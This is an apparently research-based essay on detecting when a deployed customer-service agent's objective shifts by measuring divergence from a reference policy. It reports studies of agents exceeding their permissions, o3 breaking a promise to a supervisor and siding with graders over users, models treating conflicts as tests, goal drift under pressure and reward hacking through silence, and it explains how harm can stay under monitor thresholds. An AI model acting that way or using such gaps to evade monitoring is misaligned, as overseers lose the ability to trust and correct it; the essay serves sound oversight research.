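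*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found that giving simulated customers a personality can make them behave more like people while making the agent's success rate less realistic. Replaying real customers' messages also has a drawback, because the messages fit only the conversation they came from. Kim and colleagues tested a simulator that followed a script of the real user's messages. When the agent departed from the recorded conversation, no message in the script fitted, and the simulated user mostly accepted what the agent did or told it to continue.

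It is also hard to tell whether a simulator is good. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing methods for checking simulators on ten faults deliberately introduced into simulated users, including approving broken work and favouring one agent. Two methods detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed the favouritism. The paper's own method detected all ten, but the researchers designed it after seeing what the others missed.

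The third premise is much easier to satisfy when the monitor only has to predict the agent's next action on a real ticket, because the customer, the tools and the order records are real and the shop doesn't have to simulate them.

### Using a forecast to monitor production

Deployment Simulation predicts rates, so it can't flag individual actions. A forecast of 198 lies about tools in 100,000 replies doesn't identify which replies will contain them. The graders could flag individual replies after reading them, but they would then be acting as judge models and wouldn't be using the forecast.

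The forecast can still serve as a reference for rates in production. Before launch, the shop could simulate its agent on 100,000 old tickets, use a grader to measure how often the agent pays a refund that the returns policy forbids, and keep that rate fixed. After launch, the same grader would check real tickets, and CUSUM could accumulate evidence that the rate had risen.

Errors in the forecast can cause false alarms. Suppose the forecast is 10 incidents per 100,000 replies but the real rate is 15 from the start, a typical error of a factor of 1.5. In 700,000 replies, the monitor would count about 105 incidents instead of the predicted 70. The standard deviation from chance alone would be about 8.4, so the count would be more than four standard deviations too high. To avoid a false alarm, the shop would have to allow for errors of perhaps a factor of two or three, but it would then miss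 a real doubling of the rate.

The shop could also measure the rate in the first few weeks and keep both figures. A large gap between them would be a reason to examine the agent and the simulation. The measured rate would also be the more precise baseline for detecting later changes.

Rates also change without a new model, so a rate measured in one week is an unreliable guide to the next. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median behaviour, the weekly rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed between one model and the next. For the behaviours with the largest variation, the rate changed more between models than within one model's deployment. OpenAI had adjusted its models' instructions and other settings during the deployments, so some of the variation may have come from those changes rather than from users.

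A simulation is unlikely to include very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method, as tested, to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations. Yet a company whose agent handles a million conversations a day would encounter the failure about once every ten days.

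Developers could simulate more of the conversations in which trouble seems likely, then correct the estimate for the skewed sample. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions, but it can't reveal a failure that none of the old conversations would trigger. For instance, if the shop let its agent issue gift cards, no earlier ticket would show a customer trying to exploit that ability.

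## Changes of behaviour and changes of objective

Even with a perfect reference, the monitor measures only what the agent does. The argument's fourth premise is that if the agent's objective changes, some action that the monitor records will change too. But actions and objectives can each change without the other, so there are four cases.

| | The agent's actions change | The agent's actions stay the same |
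|---|---|---|
| **Its objective changes** | The agent starts to aim at high ratings and approves refunds for worn coats | The agent starts to aim at high ratings while the shop isn't collecting any, and carries on as before |
| **Its objective stays the same** | An update lets the agent read photographs, and it approves refunds for cracks it used to miss | The agent carries on as before |

The monitor can only detect whether the agent's behaviour has changed (the columns), but the shop wants to know whether the agent's objective has changed (the rows). The monitor raises an alarm after the photograph update, even though the objective is the same. It also misses the new objective while the shop collects no ratings.

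### More skill, different actions

Suppose the photograph update leads the agent to approve 50 more refunds a day, all of them deserved. The approval rate rises from 60% to 65%, and a CUSUM on that rate raises an alarm as quickly as if the 50 refunds had been for worn coats. A reference that predicts the decision on each ticket could be worse if it can't read photographs. It would predict refusals on the tickets where the agent has improved, so the agent's best new decisions would get the highest divergence scores.

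Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, produced a harmless change of this kind with Riverraid, a video game in which a plane flies over a river. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes and rewarded them for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks generally flew better, shot less and survived much longer. They also scored more of the points that the game itself awards for passing checkpoints.

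In a traffic simulation from the same paper, more capable agents produced a worse result. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded agents for a high average speed where a side road joins a motorway. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress.

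Within each simulation, the small and large agents had trained on the same reward. A monitor that used a small agent as its reference would have detected a difference in both simulations, but the size of that difference would not have shown whether the larger agent was flying better or blocking a road.

### Objectives that fit the same actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. Its methods represent the objective as a reward function, which assigns points to each step, and usually assume that the agent acts to collect as many points as it can. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are a great many, and they always include the function that gives zero points for everything, because then all policies score the same.

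Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains. Suppose an agent sometimes takes each of its best actions and never takes any other. A reward function R fits its behaviour if there are numbers Ψ(s), one for each situation s, such that

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s) for each action a that the agent takes

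and the left side is smaller than Ψ(s) for every other action. Here s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ, as before, gives later points less weight. Ψ(s) is the most the agent can expect to collect from s onwards. Almost any choice of Ψ leads to some R that fits.

When a ticket ends with one decision, the condition requires only that the agent's choice earns more than the alternatives. For the broken kettle, approving might earn 1 point and refusing 0, or approving might earn 5 and refusing 4.9.

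The shop has to notice when its agent's objective changes, but it doesn't have to identify the objective. The ambiguity therefore matters when the old and new objectives recommend the same actions on the tickets that actually arrive.

Suppose the shop asks only members of its loyalty scheme to rate the agent. Members send 5% of the tickets, and the shop should refuse 40% of their claims, which is 2% of all tickets. An agent with the objective "refund correctly" would refuse these claims, while one with the objective "maximise customer ratings" would approve them. The two objectives don't conflict on the other 98% of tickets. A member with a broken kettle deserves a refund and will be pleased to get it. Other customers can't leave a rating, so an agent that aims at ratings has no reason to start treating them differently.

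The shop can learn a lot about which objective the agent has from the 2% of tickets, but nothing from the other 98%, however many it collects. Suppose an agent that aims at correct decisions refuses 98% of the claims in the smaller group, and an agent that aims at ratings refuses 2% of them. By Bayes' theorem, a single refusal then multiplies the odds that the agent aims at correct decisions rather than ratings by 49. About 20 of these tickets arrive every day, and the reference gives each a 0.02 probability of approval, so a shift in objective would set off alarms within hours.

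The fourth premise therefore holds when the conflicting tickets are reasonably common and the monitor records the decision that matters. It fails when there are no such tickets. Suppose a model update in March gives the agent the new objective, but the shop doesn't start collecting ratings until September. For six months, the agent takes the same action on every ticket as it would have under the old objective. The first alarms go off in September, so the shop's dated list of changes will suggest that the ratings are the cause, rather than the update. Comparing the agent with a copy saved at launch would reveal the difference, because that copy would still refuse the coats. A copy saved in May wouldn't help, because it would already have the new objective and would approve them too.

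Nobody loses money during those six months, because the refunds are correct. But the shop may then trust the agent with larger refunds because divergence stayed low.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some of the ambiguity about an agent's objective never affects its behaviour. Suppose an objective gives the agent three points for obtaining a photograph and subtracts them when the ticket closes. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the agent will make the same choices as it would without the bonus, whatever tickets arrive.

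The ambiguity about situations the agent never enters is more serious. Skalse and colleagues show that the agent's behaviour tells us almost nothing about the rewards in those situations, except that entering them would be no better than what the agent already does. If the shop has never let its agent issue gift cards, ten years of refunds are equally consistent with an agent that would issue gift cards properly and one that would give them to anybody who asked.

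When the consequences of a familiar action change, objectives that used to lead to the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour. Suppose half of all escalated tickets end in a refund. One possible objective gives 1 point for any escalation. A second gives 10 points if the escalation ends in a refund and −8 if it doesn't, which also averages 1, so the agent would escalate equally often under both. If new staff then grant refunds on 90% of escalated tickets, the average score per escalation stays at 1 under the first objective but rises to 8.2 under the second, so an agent with the second objective would start to escalate far more.

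Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has different consequences in two environments, reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one can differ by any amount in the other. We therefore can't determine what an agent will aim for in deployment by watching it in a simulation, even if the simulation is only slightly wrong.

An agent's probabilities can reveal more than its choices do. One common model assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes takes worse ones, less often the worse they are:

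π(a | s) ∝ exp(β × A(s, a))

A(s, a) is the advantage of action a, the difference in points between it and the best action, and β measures how consistently the agent picks the best action. If an agent behaves this way, its action probabilities identify its reward function, except for the differences just described.

In the coat example, the reference is 44 times as likely to refuse as to approve. Under this model, an objective that halved the advantage of refusing would cut that ratio to 6.6. Approvals would become much more common even though refusing was still the best action, which is a reason to monitor probabilities instead of only the most likely action. The model's assumption is strong, however, and Skalse and colleagues note that even human demonstrations rarely fit it.

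### The coin at the end of the level

An early experiment with the video game CoinRun showed that a trained agent can have the wrong objective without anyone noticing. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right and was the only source of points. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

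In training, the objectives "get the coin" and "run to the right" would have produced the same actions. Even after the test, the agent could have been heading for the wall that had stood next to the coin, rather than simply running to the right. The researchers needed further experiments to favour running right over heading for the wall.

Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze game, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

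Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels, so that the objectives conflicted there, taught the agent to pursue the coin far more reliably. The shop's conflicting tickets also make up 2% of the total, but they can only reveal an objective that the agent already has.

Later work found other remedies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level would collect them wherever they appeared. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by practising on the altered levels without reward information.

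The agent's objective didn't change in any of the tests with moved coins. The agent had been running to the right since training, and a frozen copy would also have run past the coin, so the divergence between them would have been near zero. Only a reference that pursued the coin could have revealed the fault, and it would have matched the agent until the first level with a moved coin.

### Polynomaly

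Polynomaly, a benchmark from Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation paper, comes closest to a direct test of monitoring with a trusted reference. The researchers trained agents of various sizes on flawed rewards in a traffic simulation and an epidemic simulation. One researcher then labelled each agent acceptable or problematic by how well it did on the true reward, and the team left out unclear cases. They used a small or medium-sized agent with acceptable results as the reference.

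1. The agent under test runs in the simulation.
2. At regular intervals, software gives the reference the same situation and measures the distance between the two agents' action probabilities, using Jensen-Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance.
3. Software combines the distances from the whole run into a score, either their average or their range (the largest minus the smallest).
4. The higher the score, the more suspicious the agent.

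The table shows the AUC for three detectors, where 50% is chance.

| Flaw in the reward | Agents tested (problematic) | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic: wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic: speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic: speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
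| Traffic bottleneck: wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic: political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Choosing the best detector for each task would give at least 71% on every task, but the shop would need examples of harmful agents to know which detector to choose.

In the epidemic simulation, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly worse than chance, while the range of the Hellinger distance reached 88%. The larger agents imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. A sharp disagreement at a few moments could widen the range while barely changing the average, which may explain the gap between the two scores.

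These scores are imprecise. The first task has seven problematic agents and three acceptable ones, which make only 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise the AUC by almost five points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score across all thresholds. On the first task, it was 0.824 for all three detectors, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten agents.

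The result is also only indirect evidence about objective shifts. The reference and the agents under test had trained on the same flawed reward, and the problematic agents had mostly found a more effective way to pursue it. The benchmark therefore measures how well divergence separates harmful differences from harmless ones, and divergence did not do so reliably.

The shop might detect changes better by comparing its agent with a frozen copy of itself, because in Polynomaly even the acceptable agents differed from the reference in size and training, which raised the noise floor.

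### Agents under pressure

Language-model agents usually receive their goals in words, so researchers can assign one goal and then try to push the agent towards another. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. For example, they told an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it emails from unhappy clients and news of rivals making more money. None of these messages directly told the agent to change its goal.

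The researchers had sorted the stocks into two groups, one for each goal. They measured drift by comparing the agent with its own run under no pressure:

drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if this is negative

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right stocks without pressure, and φ_e is the share under pressure. If the agent put 80% into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The unpressured run is the reference, and the drift score measures divergence from it.

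The four models, all from 2024, drifted in both directions. With a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Telling the agent that the goal was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly.

In another version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to low emissions. They failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones. Without the added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer. A monitor that compared only its purchases would have found almost nothing wrong. The shop's monitor should therefore count doing nothing as an action, such as leaving a difficult customer's ticket unanswered.

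This supports the fourth premise in a favourable setting. The drift was visible because the researchers had built a market in which no trade could serve both goals. If green companies had also been the most profitable, an agent could have switched goals without changing its trades.

It is also unclear how far the agents' objectives had changed. When the researchers replaced an agent's earlier messages with random text, the agent tended to continue in the same meaningless way, which suggests that the drift came partly from agents imitating their own past behaviour. But agents that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal when asked what their goal was.

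More recent models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 steps under pressure to abandon profit, all except the older GPT-4o-mini kept pursuing it, apart from minor fluctuations.

Some of the remaining drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini deviated from its goal until the researchers told it explicitly to use its entire budget, including the money in stocks it already held. A monitor would have recorded a divergence even though the agent had only misunderstood its instructions. At the shop, a reviewer who finds several strange refunds should therefore reread the agent's instructions before concluding that it has a new objective.

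### Faults the reference inherits

Menon and colleagues also let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning generally identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. In a harder version, where the agent had to return to its main goal after 32 steps on a temporary one, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. The others typically spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

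A reference that follows the agent step by step is in much the same position as a model that takes over, because it reads the agent's real history before every prediction. After 30 steps of drift, it may predict more drift, and the divergence will then stay low even though the reference's weights and instructions are sound. The shop has some protection because every ticket starts a new history, but an agent that manages a fund or a large piece of software for weeks has no such resets. The fund's monitor could show the reference only the current holdings and the original instructions, but hiding the agent's earlier steps would probably make the predictions less accurate.

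In preliminary tests with a simulated emergency room, taking over a drifted history had a quite different effect than in the trading simulation. Developers would therefore have to test their own reference on drifted histories from their own agent.

A reference can also inherit a fault from its training data. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that exceed their permissions without any attacker prompting them. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The benchmark contains 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to do the job and a tempting but forbidden shortcut.

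Across 13 models, those that completed more tasks also tended to break the rules more often. The Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed at least 90% of the tasks but exceeded their permissions in 43% to 61% of runs. These violations were mostly unnecessary, since on 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without breaking a rule.

The violations were also consistent across runs. For the three models with the highest rates, tasks that produced a violation in at least one run did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. Cao and colleagues didn't train a reference on these runs, but one trained on them would presumably learn the violations as normal.

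Suppose an agent searches the manager's mailbox in 85% of its runs, and the reference has learned this rate. By the simple score, searching the mailbox has a divergence of 0.15, while continuing without the search has a divergence of 0.85. The better-behaved run is scored as more suspicious, although neither score reaches the shop's alarm threshold of 0.95.

These rates don't show how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use. The researchers built the tasks to be tempting, and kept a task only if agents took one of the planned shortcuts in at least two of eight trial runs. They also counted only violations they had listed in advance, so agents may have broken other rules.

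Under the researchers' definition, an agent that exceeds its permissions is still pursuing the user's goal, so these violations aren't objective shifts. A monitor designed to detect change will also miss any violations that were present from the start.

The shop could reduce the problem by removing violations from the records before training its reference. The clean runs on most of the benchmark's tasks suggest that good examples would often remain. But this removes only the violations that somebody recognises, and it makes the reference a worse predictor of the agent. If the agent broke a rule in half of its runs, for example, the monitor would raise alarms constantly until somebody fixed the agent.

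### Making the objectives disagree

Developers can create situations in which objectives conflict instead of waiting for such situations to arise. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to find out whether models trained by reinforcement learning aim at what people want or at what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. The two objectives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what people want.

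The method changes what the model believes about the two parties' preferences and then measures the effect on its behaviour. One test concerns a harmless choice of programming style, between a loop and a shorter form called a list comprehension.

1. A language model writes thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
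2. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what the grader and users like, but never how an AI model responds.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks.
4. Software calculates the share of solutions with comprehensions for each copy and subtracts one share from the other:

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

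The gap is positive when the model follows the grader's preference and negative when it follows the users' preference. Stating both preferences is essential because, in early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference and models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. A model that started to write comprehensions might then have been trying to please its users.

The researchers first tried the method on models whose objective they knew, because they had trained each one to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the gaps for the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly, possibly because that model's training had been the least effective.

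They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader in conflicts with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European law. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

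| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. If the researchers had tested only the version that believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late model would have seemed more honest than the early one. Comparing the two versions showed how much the late model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

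This is good evidence that training can change what a model's choices depend on, and that developers can detect the change with the right test. But the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. If developers used it on a new model and found no gap, they couldn't be sure whether the model was indifferent to the grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

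The shop can't retrain a rented model, but it can write pairs of test tickets that differ only in one detail that shouldn't matter. For example, both customers want to return a coat after 70 days, but only one will be asked to rate the agent. Both tickets state that every customer has 30 days to return goods. Otherwise the agent might approve a member's refund because it mistakenly believed that members had longer, rather than because it had a new objective.

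With 100 such pairs, an agent that aims at correct decisions should approve about two refunds in each group. If the agent approved 15 in the group that will receive rating requests and two in the other, chance would probably not explain the difference. The shop could run the same pairs on the launch-day copy to check whether the agent had favoured those customers from the start. It would also have to keep the tickets out of the reference's training records.

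A theoretical result supports testing an agent in varied situations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that an agent's behaviour in sufficiently different environments can identify a reward function that its behaviour in one environment leaves ambiguous. The proof assumes that the agent has the same objective in every environment and that its choices are partly random, in a specific mathematical form.

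That assumption can fail if the agent recognises a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences in the prompt instead of training them into the model, some models treated the conflict as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Future models might also notice that a belief had been implanted. The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by changing one line in each of several real tickets, but an agent that aimed to pass tests would still behave well whenever it suspected one.

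Somebody also has to think of the rival objective in order to test for it. The shop could vary several details that should make no difference, such as whether the customer can leave a rating, whether a manager will read the ticket, and how much the customer usually spends. It would still miss an agent that had begun to favour customers who mention their children, unless the tickets in some pair happened to differ in whether they mentioned children.

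## How much harm can occur at low divergence

The argument's fifth premise is that if the refund agent's objective and actions have changed, the monitor will raise an alarm before the shop loses a lot of money. This premise could fail if the agent does its damage while its divergence stays low, or before enough evidence has built up. There are mathematical limits on the damage in both cases, but they are looser than one might expect.

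### What a small divergence guarantees

The basic guarantee comes from the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state in a general form. Simplifying data can never make two probability distributions easier to tell apart. The shop can apply it as follows:

1. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's probabilities for its next action and the reference's.
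2. Sort all possible actions into two groups, the ruinous ones and the rest. Let p be the agent's probability of a ruinous action and q the reference's.
3. Sorting discards detail, so the divergence between the two-group distributions is at most D:

p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)] ≤ D

4. Find the largest p that satisfies this.

Suppose the reference would take a ruinous action once in a million decisions, and the divergence is 0.01 nats per decision, about twice the divergence caused by a rise in approvals from 60% to 65%. The agent's probability of taking that action could then be as high as about 1.6 in a thousand, some 1,600 times the reference's. With one decision on each of 1,000 tickets a day, the reference would take the action once in 1,000 days on average, while the agent could take it more than once a day.

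| Reference's probability | Divergence per decision | Agent's highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 nats | 0.023% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 nats | 0.08% |

Reducing the divergence tenfold lowers the limit on how often the agent can take a harmful action about sevenfold, but making the reference's probability for that action a thousand times smaller only halves the limit. If the reference gives the action zero probability, any chance of the agent taking it makes the divergence infinite, but a monitor that raises the reference's probabilities to at least 0.001 loses this protection. With that minimum, the agent can take the action on up to 0.8% of decisions at a divergence of 0.01.

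A low average divergence guarantees even less over many decisions, because the divergences add up. A total of 13.8 nats is enough for an agent to take, with certainty, an action that the reference would take one time in a million, since ln(1,000,000) is 13.8. At an average of 0.01 nats per ticket, the shop's agent reaches that total in about 1,400 tickets, or a day and a half. It could take such an action on one of those tickets and match the reference exactly on all the others.

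These limits also assume a fixed reference. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on robot policies, gives an example in which a policy moves the same small distance at every update. If each version diverges from the previous one by d, the policy diverges from the original by K²d after K updates. With weekly updates of 0.001 nats each, the divergence from the original would be 2.7 nats after a year.

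Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the same inequality also applies to average damage, provided the damage has a maximum. Suppose a ticket can cost the shop at most $10,000, and the reference's mistakes cost an average of $1 per ticket. At a divergence of 0.01, the agent's mistakes could cost an average of up to about $38 per ticket.

If the possible harm from a decision has no ceiling, the average harm may have no limit even at low divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme values become rare only slowly, the average can be arbitrarily high at an arbitrarily small divergence. For example, suppose that under the reference the probability of losing more than x dollars is 1/x². An agent that loses $1 million once in 10,000 decisions adds $100 to the average loss, with a divergence of about 0.0017.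 An agent that loses $1 billion once in ten million decisions also adds $100, but its divergence is only 0.0000024.

Kwa and colleagues wrote about the scores used to train language models. The scoring models they tested seemed to have light tails, and with light tails a small divergence does limit the average. Financial losses may have heavier tails. A hard cap on what the agent can pay removes the problem at any monitor threshold. *SteinGate* (2026) instead compares the whole distribution of an agent's costs with a safe reference distribution, because an agent can meet a limit on average cost even with rare catastrophes, if many safe runs offset them.

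### Evidence that comes too late

Suppose the agent takes a ruinous action on 1.6 of every 1,000 tickets and otherwise behaves like the reference. If we allow one false alarm per 100,000 tickets, Lorden's formula divides the natural log of 100,000 (about 11.5) by the divergence (0.01), giving a detection delay of about 1,150 tickets. By then, the agent will have taken about two ruinous actions.

A CUSUM designed for this change passes its threshold of 11.5 nats only at the second ruinous action, because nearly all the evidence comes from those actions and each adds about 7.4 nats. The shop's separate threshold of 0.95 for single actions would hold the first ruinous payment, because a one-in-a-million action scores 0.999999.

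Smaller losses can also add up before an alarm. The table applies Lorden's formula to three changes in the approval rate, assuming every extra refund is wrong and costs $120.

| Change in approvals | Tickets before the alarm | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 90% | 51 | 15 | $1,800 |
| 60% to 65% | 2,200 | 110 | $13,000 |
| 60% to 62.5% | 8,800 | 220 | $26,000 |

The smallest change costs the most. Halving the change halves the loss per ticket but roughly quadruples the time to detection.

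### Limits from control engineering

Control engineers have studied the same question for detectors that use residuals, like the one on the pump. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) considers a controller that estimates the state of a physical system by correcting its predictions with each new measurement. The paper calculates how inaccurate an attacker can make these estimates by replacing the controller's commands while keeping the measurements close to normal.

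Let ε be the divergence per measurement between what the controller receives and what it would normally receive. For a system with one sensor, the limit is:

extra error ≤ δ − 1, where δ is the larger solution of δ = 1 + 2ε + ln δ

The error is the mean squared error in the controller's estimate of the measured quantity, divided by the normal variance of the residual. The extra error is zero when the divergence ε is zero, and at most 0.21 when ε is 0.01. For a pump whose residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 litres a minute, 0.21 is equivalent to an additional error of about 0.23 litres a minute. Reducing the 0.21 limit to a tenth of its value would require a divergence about a hundred times smaller.

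This limit applies to every possible detector, and it is much more reassuring than the one for ruinous refunds. But it depends on strong assumptions. The system has to be linear, with normally distributed noise, and only the commands can change, not the sensor readings. Every change inside the system has to affect the measurements. Most importantly, the harm has to be an error in the quantity that the sensor measures. The shop's monitor records actions, but the harm from a refund also depends on facts that the monitor may not have, such as whether the receipt is genuine.

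A more widely applicable idea is to judge detectors by the harm they let through. *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Cardenas and colleagues, 2016) proposed measuring the damage an undetected attacker could do and comparing it with the rate of false alarms. Of two detectors with the same false alarm rate, the better one allows less damage. The shop could compare its monitors in the same way, measuring damage in dollars.

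### Weighting alarms by damage

A threshold can also depend on how much harm an attack could do. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) simulated a day in a water network where an attack does more damage when demand is high. The defender chooses thresholds, and the attacker, who knows them, starts at the hour that will cause the most damage.

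With the best fixed threshold, detection took six hours and the worst attack did 99 units of damage. The best varying thresholds made the alarm very insensitive for the first 11 hours of the day, then cut the detection delay to one hour around the midday peak and to three hours afterwards. This reduced the damage from the worst attack to 39 units and the total loss, which includes false alarms and threshold changes, from 181.86 to 138.88. The calculation assumes the defender knows how much damage is possible at each hour and how long each threshold takes to detect an attack.

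The shop has an easier job because it knows the amount of each refund before paying it. It could multiply the surprise of each approval by the amount and hold any payment that scores above 400. The refund for the $120 coat scores 3.91 × 120, or 469, so the shop would hold it. An equally surprising refund for a $12 mug scores 47 and would go through. The shop would hold a $4,000 refund for furniture even if the reference gave it a probability of 0.8, because it would score 893.

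But if the reference gave the furniture refund a probability of 0.98, the refund would score only 81. This could happen if a forged receipt misled both the agent and the reference. So the shop also needs to require a person to approve any large payment it can't recover, whatever the divergence. If one ticket in 500 involves a refund above $1,000, that means two approvals a day. The list of actions that need approval should stay short, since people who approve requests all day tend to approve the dangerous ones too.

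### Staying near a trusted policy

Developers also limit divergence during training. In reinforcement learning, the reward never captures exactly what people want, so developers often penalise the model for diverging from a base policy that they trust more. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this offers little protection if the base policy only imitates the people or system that developers trust.

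The shop's reference is also an imitation, learned from the healthy agent's records. Suppose the healthy agent never pays a refund into a stranger's bank account, but the reference gives this a probability of 0.5% because those records contain few tickets about bank details. If the deployed agent starts making such payments on 0.5% of those tickets, its divergence from the reference is zero, although its divergence from the healthy agent is infinite. The average score would never reveal the change, and only the threshold for single actions would stop the payments.

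Imitations are least reliable in novel situations. Suppose the shop opens in Canada. Its past records fit two rules equally well: follow the returns policy everywhere, or follow it until the first Canadian ticket arrives and then approve everything. A careful imitator can't rule out the second rule, so it gives that rule a small probability that depends on how long the exception takes to describe. If describing the exception takes an extra 20 bits, the second rule gets about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first rule's weight. An agent that followed the second rule would then have a total divergence of at most about 14 nats, however many Canadian tickets it handled.

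Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. After any event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while its total divergence stays below a limit. That limit depends mainly on how short a description of the event and the reward can be, and not on how safely the trusted people behave. Collecting more records reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

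The proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and an agent capable enough to find the high-reward policy. It implies a safety risk only if the policies with the highest rewards are harmful, as Cohen and colleagues argue they often are. They also ran an experiment in which they trained an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher, and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

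With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model treated this as neutral and gave half marks. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, and further silence added almost none. When a language model compared the transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to that of this agent 88.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same limit, the average divergence per token was lower, but the agent was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of the average per token.

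The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward. It also suggests that a monitor has the best chance of detecting the change when the agent switches to silence. After that, the reference's input history is full of silence, so it predicts more.

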